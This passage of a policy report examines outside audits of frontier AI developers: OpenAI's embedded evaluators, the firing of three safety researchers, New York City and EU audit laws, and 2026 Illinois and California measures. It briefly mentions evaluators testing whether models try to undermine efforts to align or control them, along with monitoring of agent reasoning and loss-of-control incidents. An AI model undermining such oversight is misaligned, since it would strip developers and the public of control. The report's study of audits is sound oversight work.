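On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The assessors receive access to some of the resources that OpenAI's own researchers use, which may include source code, training data, monitoring systems and unfinished models. ITPro quotes OpenAI as saying that this access is "based on what each evaluation needs".

METR will examine alignment (whether models pursue the goals their developers intend) and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish results.

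Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a pilot in which six Apollo staff will spend four months inside OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine attempts to align or control them or their successors. They will look at training, tests and internal use, and assess whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. OpenAI agreed that Apollo can publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo calls "meta-transparency" and considers essential. Without such a right, an evaluator that never saw an important system might be unable to disclose that.

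In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge because they don't have employee-level access. He notes that OpenAI presented the programme as meeting its White House commitments and didn't mention the pledge. His objection fairly describes the first phase. OpenAI says that more embedded work will follow, so it may still keep the pledge, but access that depends on the needs of each evaluation differs from employee-level access, which lets an evaluator follow up something unexpected in a document it had no particular reason to open.

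#### What the companies had carried out by December

By December 2026, METR's team had begun work at Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed contracts for its first phase. If Apollo's four months began with the announcement, they will end in March 2027. The available evidence is therefore mostly about what evaluators are allowed to do, with little about what they have found.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR could reach AAL-2 on this reference's reading, since it offers continuing access to documents, internal tools and staff. AAL-3 would also require several accredited auditors, white-box access to every model, and a way to account for all the company's computing power. OpenAI's assessors may get evidence as deep as AAL-2 requires, but each examines only a limited subject. If none of them examines who can copy the weights, for example, that risk will remain unaudited even if all four reports are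 good. Both grades are provisional because they are based on the access the companies promised. A published report could show whether the evaluators received it.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. In early October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

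Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during that investigation. In a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him he was fired because of how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He added that talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI told him that he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as a suggestion that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies. Wang wrote that the dismissals sent remaining staff the message that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups.

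OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, it said an internal investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the researchers described in their open letter. It denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns, and said many of its researchers worked productively with outside safety organisations. It declined to give details because it generally keeps employment matters private. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report in which unnamed people said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

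The two accounts disagree about whether the researchers shared anything they shouldn't have, and about OpenAI's motive. Outsiders can't settle either question without knowing what information OpenAI had in mind. The company could be right about its rules and still have enforced them more strictly against critics. The researchers could also have sincerely believed that their work allowed them to do something the rules didn't allow.

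Balesni feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR, but this has not happened. METR was among the four assessors that OpenAI signed in November. The effect on employees is harder to see. The three said in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to talk. An employee who isn't sure what counts as sensitive can stay safe by telling evaluators as little as possible. OpenAI could reduce this fear by writing down what staff may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those limits. This would also make real leaks easier to identify, so it would be useful whichever account is true.

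### Audits that leave no public record

In all of these cases, the company gave evaluators access and the evaluators were able to publish. A developer that refuses an audit usually has no duty to tell anyone, and an evaluator that hopes to be invited later has little reason to complain. The public record therefore probably makes the industry look more open than it is. According to Brundage and colleagues, most evaluators still had only the access of an ordinary user at the end of 2025.

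Companies can also keep results private when evaluators need their permission to publish. Suppose evaluators find serious problems in 10 of 20 assessments. If companies allow all 10 favourable reports but only 2 of the unfavourable ones, the public sees serious problems in 2 of 12 reports, or about 17 per cent, when the real figure is 50 per cent. Anthropic's bottom tier carries this risk, although there is no evidence that the company has blocked a report. Announcing every assessment when it begins would at least show how many never led to a published report.

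The harm that audits have prevented is even harder to measure. When a company fixes a fault that an evaluator reported, its own staff might have found it later, or the fault might never have hurt anyone. If the prospect of an audit deters bad practice, evaluators also have nothing to report. Researchers could estimate these effects by comparing similar companies with and without audits, but there are only a few frontier developers, and they differ in many other ways. The Hugging Face investigation began after the attack was over, so it could at most help prevent future attacks.

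## What audit mandates already in operation have achieved

When audits are voluntary, outsiders rarely learn that a company refused one, but a legal requirement should make a missing audit obvious. For several years, New York City has required employers to get bias audits of automated hiring tools, and the European Union has required yearly audits of the largest online platforms. Neither law is aimed at frontier developers, but both show what can happen when a government orders companies to hire an outside auditor.

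### What New York City requires

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. The law covers software that screens or scores people for hiring or promotion, but only if it "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), this means the employer relies on the software's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. An employer that uses such a tool must have it independently audited every year, post a summary of the results, and notify applicants at least ten business days before using it.

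The auditor mainly compares how often different groups succeed. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4, so the women's "impact ratio" is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. If the tool produces scores instead, the auditor compares the share of each group that scored above the median. The auditor does the same for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations of race and sex. Under the "four-fifths rule", a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 suggests possible discrimination.

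The posted summary must include the rates and ratios, the number of applicants, the source of the data, and the number of people whose race or sex was unknown. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that the law doesn't require any action on the results, so an employer can keep using a tool with a very poor ratio. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

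The department that enforces the law doesn't approve auditors. Employers choose their own, as factories did under Gujarat's old rules, but an auditor can't have helped to develop or use the tool, or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor. Gujarat, however, required its auditors to hold a certificate.

Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, based on one violation a day at the top rate. It adds that the true maximum is unclear because the law doesn't say whether a violation means one tool, one applicant or one job posting.

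### Employers that post nothing

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students at Cornell University search for the required documents as a job seeker would, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants. Of the 267 then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 had posted a notice.

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. An employer with no posted audit might:

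- not use a hiring tool at all
- use one but not know about the law
- have decided that its tool falls outside the legal definition
- still be looking for an auditor
- have an audit and be hiding it
- notify applicants by email or post instead of on its website
- have posted the documents somewhere hard to find.

Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". They could count employers that complied, but not employers that violated the law, because they didn't know how many the law covered. Each employer decides for itself whether it is covered. Two companies can use the same tool and have different duties, depending on how much weight each says it gives the tool's output. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

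An employer with a bad audit can stay silent and look just like an employer that doesn't use AI, which is the obstacle to voluntary disclosure that Ronald Dye described. Some employers apparently do stay silent. Several auditors told researchers in a companion study that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer in *Null Compliance* had taken down an audit that showed ratios below 0.8 in two categories, although it may have stopped using the tool.

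Lawyers may have good reason to advise employers not to post a bad audit. A posted ratio of 0.7 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency build a discrimination case, and such a case can cost far more than the city's fines. If posting the audit adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a $5 million loss in court, the expected cost of posting is $50,000. If the city has a 2 per cent chance of catching an employer that doesn't post, and fines it $547,500, the expected cost of not posting is only about $11,000.

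### The quality of posted audits

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold under the four-fifths rule. But auditors interviewed for the companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, violate that rule. Employers with good results may be more likely to publish them, though the study can't prove this because the published ratios could also be wrong.

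Gerchick and colleagues collected a larger set of 116 audits from 44 reports published by early November 2024. This took them hundreds of hours over more than a year because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers also posted each new audit at the same web address as the last, which erased the old results. The researchers found audits for about 2 per cent of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

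Missing data can change an audit's apparent result. Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Another 40 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 8 of them. If all 40 were women, the women's selection rate was 53 out of 140, or about 38 per cent, and the ratio falls to 0.76. Gerchick and colleagues found that tools could often violate the four-fifths rule once they allowed for missing data. City rules forbid auditors to fill the gap by guessing applicants' race or sex. Auditors can also leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. In the *Null Compliance* sample, employers omitted 20 per cent of ratios for this reason, most of them for Indigenous groups.

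The required statistics don't always match how employers use a tool, either. If half the men and half the women score above the median, the ratio is 1, even if an employer interviews only the top tenth of applicants and all of them are men. The rules also let an employer rely on an audit of data pooled from many companies, as long as it contributed some of the data or is using the tool for the first time. Pooling can make a tool look fair even if it works badly at one company.

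When the law took effect, some news reports described it as requiring companies to prove that their software was free of racial and gender bias. This is a clear case of the expectations gap, since the audits report only a few statistics about two kinds of discrimination and leave out others, such as age and disability discrimination.

### How the city enforced the law

The city relied mainly on complaints, but few applicants know whether software helped reject them. *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that the city said it had received none. In testimony on a later bill, the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection reported no significant number of complaints and described its approach as "education-first".

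In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, published a review that called the department's first two years of enforcement ineffective. DLA Piper reports that 75 per cent of the test calls the Comptroller's staff made to the city's helpline never reached the department. In *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, Timko and Schmidt, whose firm offers Local Law 144 audits, add that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. The small number of complaints is therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

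The Comptroller also repeated the department's check of 32 companies with published audits. The department had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and how companies posted the results. Like the backchecks in Gujarat, the second check exposed a failure that the first reports had hidden, but here the regulator had failed, probably through carelessness rather than dishonesty. The department hadn't followed its own review procedures or consulted the city's technology office.

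All 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had posted audits, so neither review provides evidence about employers that posted nothing.

The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread violations and that it had limited resources. The first point is weak, because an agency that misses most problems will see little evidence of them. The department accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without them, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. The Comptroller concluded that the department could investigate proactively but rarely did, whereas Wright and colleagues had written that the law gave it no power to do so.

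The department has become more powerful since then. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor plans to add 71 positions to the department's staff of 450, and that in September 2026 the department announced a research division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists. In October, it and two other city agencies warned that a company can't avoid responsibility for a violation by blaming an algorithm, according to Legal 500's *New York City Broadens Its Consumer Protection And Antitrust Enforcement Agenda* (2026). The department also reached a $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay. Although that case didn't concern hiring tools, it suggests that the city can impose serious penalties when it makes a case a priority.

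### The EU's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act avoids New York's problem of not knowing whom the law covers. It applies its strictest rules to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the European Commission publishes a list of them. Under Article 37, each must pay for a yearly independent audit of whether it meets its duties under the act, including its duty to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to elections or children. Those risks can come from recommender algorithms, which choose what each user sees.

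The auditor gives one of three opinions:

- **Positive** means that the platform complied.
- **Positive with comments** means that it complied but that the auditor recommends improvements.
- **Negative** means that it failed to comply. Under the Commission's detailed rules, failing a single obligation is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

A platform can therefore receive an overall negative opinion for one minor failure or for twenty serious ones, and readers need the separate conclusion on each obligation to tell which. An auditor that can't reach a conclusion on a point must explain why. After any opinion that isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to explain how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so.

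Platforms must publish the audit, but they can remove confidential information and details that would weaken their security or harm users. The Commission and the national regulator receive the full report, with reasons for each removal. This compromise is useful because the regulators can check whether a platform removed only what it should have, though the public has to trust them to do so.

The act limits conflicts of interest more strictly than New York does. An auditor can't have sold the platform other services related to the audit in the previous year, can't charge a fee that depends on the result, and can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. But the platform still chooses and pays its auditor. *Addressing the Regulatory Gap* (Hartmann, Laranjeira de Pereira and colleagues, 2024) classifies audits by contractors as second-party, not third-party, and says they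 carry a risk of "audit washing", in which auditors cater to their clients' interests. It also discusses "audit capture", in which large companies use their market power against auditors.

Auditors also have far fewer standards to apply when they examine systemic risks. They can easily confirm that a platform wrote a risk assessment, but they have no agreed threshold for deciding whether its algorithm is too dangerous for teenagers, so two competent auditors could reach different opinions from the same evidence. The act gives approved researchers access to some platform data, so they can sometimes test a platform's claims themselves. Hartmann and colleagues want to extend this access to journalists and campaign groups, and criticise the EU's AI Act for not giving researchers similar access to AI systems.

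Even after a negative audit opinion, the Commission has to build its own case before it can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. Its first fine under the act was €120 million, imposed on X in December 2025. The Commission had opened that investigation in December 2023, almost a year before platforms published their first audits, so an audit finding can't have prompted it.

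### Detection and penalties compared

| | New York City | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether a company is covered | The company, in practice | The European Commission |
| Chance that a covered company gets an audit | Unknown | Close to certain |
| Who chooses the auditor | The employer or the tool's vendor | The platform |
| Duty to act on a bad result | None under this law | Respond to recommendations within a month |
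| Maximum fine | $1,500 per violation per day | 6 per cent of worldwide turnover |

In New York, both parts of the compliance condition were weak. The city seldom detected violations, and the fines were small for a large employer. The city can improve detection on its own, but at current fines even perfect detection might not persuade an employer to publish evidence that it fears could cost millions in court.

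The EU has made the audit almost unavoidable, and the maximum fine, €6 billion for a platform with a turnover of €100 billion, is large enough to worry any company. It is less certain that an auditor hired by the platform will find and report a violation, or that the Commission will act on the report. If a platform expects no fine after a negative opinion, it risks mainly some damage to its reputation, however high the legal maximum is.

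### Whether harm fell

These records can show how many audits companies published and how good the reports were, but they are much less useful for judging whether people are better off. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers can't know whether Local Law 144 is reducing discrimination, increasing it or just making it harder to monitor.

If the average posted ratio rose from one year to the next, for example, the tools might have become fairer, or the employers with the worst results might have stopped posting. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using its tools for jobs in New York City to comply with the law. People presumably now do that screening, and since employers don't have to publish impact ratios for human reviewers, outsiders can't tell whether applicants are treated more fairly.

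The law was also supposed to help job seekers identify and avoid biased tools. The trained students in the Cornell study often found nothing even after clicking through 17 to 19 pages, and fewer than a third of the documents they identified as possible audits were audits. In the model by Bashir and colleagues, users stop checking when it becomes too burdensome, and New York's system made checking burdensome.

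Researchers could measure discrimination more directly by sending employers matched applications, differing only in the applicant's apparent race or sex, before and after an audit law takes effect. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also requires a study of how automated tools affect employees.

### What carries over to general-purpose models

A law on frontier AI could easily avoid some of New York's mistakes. The regulator can decide who is covered, and with only a few frontier developers, it will have no trouble finding them. Developers could still dispute which models count, especially models they use only internally. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public collection of audits and a standard format, and both would work equally well for AI developers. A regulator could also arrange regular checks of its own reviews, instead of waiting two years for another agency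 to find that it was missing problems.

New York has another problem that mostly does not apply to frontier developers. Most employers lease their hiring tools, so neither they nor their auditors can usually examine the vendor's model or training data. The city has no authority over vendors based elsewhere. A frontier developer has its own model and training records, so a law that places the duty on the developer applies to the company that holds the evidence.

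But New York's audits are also far simpler than an audit of a general-purpose model. A hiring tool does one job and makes thousands of similar decisions, so an auditor can calculate a ratio from its records. A general-purpose model has many uses, and the worst harms it could cause have left no such records. A yearly audit may suit a hiring tool that rarely changes, but frontier models change too quickly for yearly audits. Job seekers can also, in theory, avoid an employer whose tool looks biased, whereas victims of a cyberattack cannot choose which model the attacker uses.

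## The audit laws and agreements of 2026

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. In September, California passed two laws on who may carry out AI audits, though neither requires developers to have one. Later that month, six technology companies signed an accord with the White House that promises outside assessment. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require audits nationally. In August, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking the EU's AI Act. Several of those developers had already promised outside testing under the EU's voluntary Code of Practice.

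By December 2026, neither state's laws had led to a required audit. The texts of these laws are evidence of what governments ask for and what the penalties could deter, but not of how well the audits will work.

| | Illinois | California | White House Accord | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | Signed; in force from January 2027, audits from 2028 | Signed; state agency writing the rules | Signed, voluntary | AI Act in force; Code of Practice voluntary |
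| Must a developer have an audit? | Yes, if large | No | Promised, not required | Code signatories promise outside tests, with exceptions |
| Who picks the auditor | The developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, but the Commission can appoint its own experts |
| What the auditor may see | "Reasonably necessary" materials | Left to the contract | Not specified | Enough of the model to test it properly |
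| What the public gets | A summary and a redacted report | No audit report required | Nothing required | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
| Maximum fine for the developer | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | None for skipping an audit | None | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Penalty for a bad auditor | None in the act | Removal from the state's register | None | None in the AI Act |

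The FRONTIER Act is missing from the table because Congress can still change its provisions. Jefferson Public Radio reported in October that Ted Lieu, a California congressman, had called for a committee vote on it. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027.

### Which developers need an audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) applies its audit rule to "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Each must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A start-up that trained an equally powerful model with investors' money would be exempt if its revenue did not exceed the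 threshold.

From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, which will publish a list of those that have filed. The list should make a missing audit easy to notice, whereas in New York City outsiders can't tell which employers need one. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires an equivalent audit of frontier developers.

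The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Illinois threshold. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice agree to have independent outside evaluators test such models. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as one they have already assessed, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. The second exception could matter a great deal while so few organisations can do the testing.

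California regulates the auditors through two laws. Under AB 1405, anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" AI audit from 2029 must be registered with the state. SB 813 lets auditors apply for a higher, voluntary status as an independent verification organization (IVO). Its final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), states that no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to operate in California.

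Governor Gavin Newsom signed both laws on 9 September, and nine days later he issued Executive Order N-9-26 to speed them up. According to Mondaq (2026), the state must now publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 instead of the start of 2028. The register must also open in 2027, though Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline.

The order could lead to stronger rules. It required the state agency to consult national experts and send the governor's office recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four ideas:

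- placing IVO staff inside frontier AI companies
- having IVOs check the companies' risk assessments, safety frameworks and transparency reports
- an emergency "kill switch" for the most advanced models, which the government would verify
- wider reporting of incidents in which a developer loses control of a model.

The order made these subjects for study, and developers have no duty to adopt any of them under the two laws.

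### Keeping a promise or being safe enough

In Illinois, the auditor checks whether a developer has "substantially complied" with its duties. The main duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework covering ten topics, including how the developer decides that a model could be catastrophically dangerous, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models it uses internally. The act lets each developer set its own limits, but it defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from one incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon.

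Suppose one developer promises to hold back any model that completes more than 20 of 100 hacking exercises, while another sets its limit at 80. Each trains a model that completes 50. The first developer holds its model back, the second releases its own, and both pass the audit. A developer can also be fined for breaking its own framework, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the promises vague. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls in detail and recommend improvements where it finds violations. This may expose a framework that promises little, but a developer can't fail merely for setting a high limit.

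The FRONTIER Act would give an independent organisation the harder task of deciding whether a company's safety protocols are rigorous enough, judged against "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk", according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. OpenAI supports the audit requirement but has not endorsed the whole bill. An auditor applying this test could fail the second developer, but only if someone had defined the acceptable level of risk. The auditors of Europe's online platforms have no agreed threshold for systemic risks.

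California's covered audits examine the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813* describes an earlier version of the bill that included a second kind of audit, against an "advanced safety standard", which the legislature later dropped. It isn't clear that a test of only a model's abilities counts as a covered audit under the final laws, so some evaluators may not have to register.

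The White House Accord sets out four layers of checks. The company sets up internal controls, an internal team tests them, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether they work as intended, and an independent committee of the board makes sure the company fixes any problems. The National Law Review points out that the one-page accord contains no testing methods, auditor qualifications or rules on independence. Two companies could undergo very different assessments and both claim to have kept their word.

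### What the auditor and the public can see

Under the Illinois act, an auditor is entitled to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act doesn't specify whether the auditor may examine the model's weights or run its own tests. An auditor could argue that it needs to test a model to check the developer's own results, but it would have to persuade the developer, which is its client and can hire a different auditor the next year.

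Employees are another source of evidence. The act protects safety staff who report serious dangers or violations to state or federal authorities or to certain people within the company, but not those who report to an outside auditor. After the dismissals at OpenAI, an employee might reasonably want that protection before telling an auditor what the documents leave out.

Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe what kind of information it removed and why. Unlike METR at Anthropic, the auditor has no stated right to comment on the removals. The act also gives the attorney general and the state agency only the redacted report. The developer must keep the full version, and a court could presumably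 order it to hand that over, but officials may not know that they need it. Under the EU's rules for online platforms, regulators receive the full audit report automatically.

In California, the auditor gives its report to the company. According to Mondaq, the report must cover the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its own safety standards, and how it should fix any deficiencies. IVOs also send the legislature a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding, but it doesn't include what they found at each company.

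The accord doesn't require companies to publish anything. EU developers that follow the Code of Practice send detailed safety reports to the Commission's AI Office and publish a summary only if doing so helps to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Act also allows the Commission to demand access to a model, including its source code, and to appoint independent experts to evaluate it.

### What a false statement costs

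Illinois forbids frontier developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also can't mislead people about whether they follow their framework. Statements that were reasonable and made in good faith are exempt. A first violation can cost up to $1 million and each later one up to $3 million, and only the attorney general can sue for these fines. The section on fines names only large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act but doesn't face a fine under it.

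The same section sets no fine for auditors. The lead auditor must sign the report, but someone who signs a false one can be punished or sued only under other laws or contracts. The client is the party most likely to have a contract with the auditor, and a client that wanted a false clean report won't sue over it.

California has stronger sanctions for auditors. According to the official summary reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state can investigate alleged violations, remove an auditor from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. Misrepresentations in an audit report can also lead to an IVO's suspension. An auditor removed from the register could no longer legally sell covered audits in the state, so a specialist might lose most of its business.

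Whether this is enough depends on how often false reports come to light. In the earlier example, an auditor with a 0.2 chance of exposure would report honestly only if it stood to lose more than $15 million. A firm with $20 million of Californian audit work at risk would therefore report honestly. If the chance of exposure were only 0.05, the loss would have to exceed $60 million. The register lets the public report misconduct, but few people will see the evidence behind a frontier audit. Regular reinspection of past audits would do more to raise the chance of exposure.

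The legislature also weakened one safeguard while revising the bill. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only during the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job with the client right after finishing a favourable report.

### What Illinois's fines can deter

The calculation below applies the compliance condition to Illinois and assumes that:

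- the attorney general wins every case and the court imposes the maximum fine
- the developer loses nothing else, such as customers or reputation
- innocent developers never pay
- each case involves a single violation.

Dividing the saving by the fine then gives the chance of detection that would be needed.

| Saving from the violation | Detection needed, first violation ($1 million) | Detection needed, later violation ($3 million) |
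|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | above 10% | above 3.3% |
| $500,000 | above 50% | above 17% |
| $1 million | fine too small | above 33% |
| $2.5 million | fine too small | above 83% |
| $10 million | fine too small | fine too small |

The developer in the running example saves $10 million by skipping safety tests and has a 0.4 chance of being caught, so its expected first fine is only $400,000. The total penalty must exceed $25 million to deter it, so more than $24 million would have to come from lost business, damaged reputation or other laws. The attorney general might treat the skipped tests, the broken framework and the misleading public report as three violations. If the court fined the last two at the higher rate, the total would be $7 million, which is still less than the developer saved. For a company with over $500 million in annual revenue, a first fine is less than 0.2 per cent of that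 revenue.

The fines are better suited to ensuring that the audit takes place. The state will know which developers owe one, so the chance of being caught without one is close to 100 per cent. An AAL-1 audit, at an estimated $300,000 to $600,000, is cheaper than the first fine of $1 million, but an AAL-2 audit costs at least as much as that fine. The act doesn't specify a level, so unless auditing standards require more, a developer that wants only to comply will probably buy the shallower audit.

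The EU's maximum fine is far larger, at 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. On the same assumptions, that fine would deter a developer from skipping a test to save €10 million if the chance of detection were above 1.7 per cent. However, the Commission is unlikely to impose the maximum fine for one skipped test, and because the Code is voluntary, it would have to prove that the developer broke the AI Act itself. The Act also allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information, which makes deceiving the Commission riskier than ignoring the Code.

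### Mandatory audits or liability protection for volunteers

SB 813 began as an attempt to encourage developers to volunteer for audits. The source of the bill was Fathom, a non-profit that wants a market of private auditors, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). The bill later lost its main incentive, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). In the early version, private organisations approved by the attorney general would have certified AI models. If a certified model later injured someone or damaged property, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care, and the victim would have had to prove otherwise.

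The final law provides only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm caused by AI. According to Mondaq, the exact meaning is unclear, but courts may count an audit in the developer's favour. The wording doesn't require the developer to have passed the audit. A court would presumably want to know the result, and an audit that found serious faults could help the victim if the developer failed to fix them.

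The difference between the two versions could be worth millions of dollars to a developer. Suppose it faces a $100 million lawsuit that it has a 30 per cent chance of losing. If the presumption in the early version cut that chance to 15 per cent, the developer would save $15 million on average, far more than an audit costs. If the final version cut it only to 29 per cent, the developer would save $1 million on average, which might not cover a thorough audit.

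Supporters of liability protection argue that it gives companies a reason to seek audits without the state having to prescribe everything in advance. But strong protection makes a clean report more valuable, giving developers more reason to look for a lenient auditor. People harmed by a badly audited model would then find it harder to get compensation. The incentive to seek audits is also weakest for the worst disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and gains nothing from protection against claims above that amount.

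A legal mandate reaches companies that would never volunteer for an audit, probably including some of the most careless. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind AB 1405, told Jefferson Public Radio that strong legal requirements can prevent companies from testing their models just for show. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns that organisations assessed under a legal requirement tend to do the minimum, and that assessors find it harder to win support for deeper changes.

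Anthropic has voluntarily given METR's staff access similar to an employee's, which is more than Illinois will require of any developer. Illinois can force a reluctant developer to hire an auditor, but it probably can't make the developer help the auditor willingly. For catastrophic risks, a mandatory minimum still seems safer than relying on voluntary audits, because the developers that refuse an audit may be the ones that most need it. The law could also reward developers that go beyond the minimum.

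### Private auditors or government inspectors

All of the new American measures rely on private auditors. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues compared who carries out audits in nine industries, mostly in the United States. Their examples include aircraft certification, cybersecurity at nuclear power plants, company accounts, medical software and large online platforms. They rated each industry on features such as how uncertain and severe its risks are, how invasive audits must be, how sensitive the information is, and how much a few companies dominate the market. Public bodies tended to play a larger part in industries that scored highly on these features.

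In nuclear cybersecurity, for example, public officials collect the evidence together with the plants' staff and judge it themselves. Frontier AI resembles such industries in that its worst risks are uncertain, an auditor may need access to the model weights, and only a few companies build the most advanced models.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests of models, especially tests that need grey-box or white-box access. Private auditors, under public supervision, can check a company's governance and security and run black-box tests. On this view, Illinois is right to use private auditors, since its audits mainly concern governance. But Illinois has no public body to test the models themselves, while the EU gives the Commission the power to do so.

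The study describes what governments do but doesn't measure whether it works. It assumes that an arrangement is effective when it suits the industry. Nine cases are also too few to rule out other explanations for the pattern. For instance, governments might take charge of nuclear security because of its military history, not because public inspectors do better work.

Government inspectors don't need the company to rehire them, and they can hold security clearances and use legal powers to gain access, but private firms can hire and change direction faster. In a rough first estimate, Stein and colleagues suggest that a large jurisdiction might need hundreds of public staff to audit advanced AI, as in nuclear safety and the life sciences. That is similar to the number of people who now evaluate frontier AI at specialised organisations worldwide, so governments would be competing with auditors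 and developers for the same experts.

Governments and private firms can also divide a single audit, which Stein and colleagues separate into developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging that evidence. A private firm could run the tests to a government's specification and pass the results to public officials, who would decide whether the developer had complied. This would keep the final decision away from anyone who depends on the developer for work, but officials would still have to trust the firm to collect the evidence properly.

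### Strict standards now or later

Illinois expects auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards for checking a company's internal controls, but there are no agreed standards for auditing a developer's claims about catastrophic risk. In The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski, who co-founded an AI assurance company, write that the Illinois act calls for a profession that does not exist. Accounting firms know how to check an organisation against a written standard but lack experience with frontier models. Evaluators such as METR have the technical skill but mostly test models and don't certify compliance.

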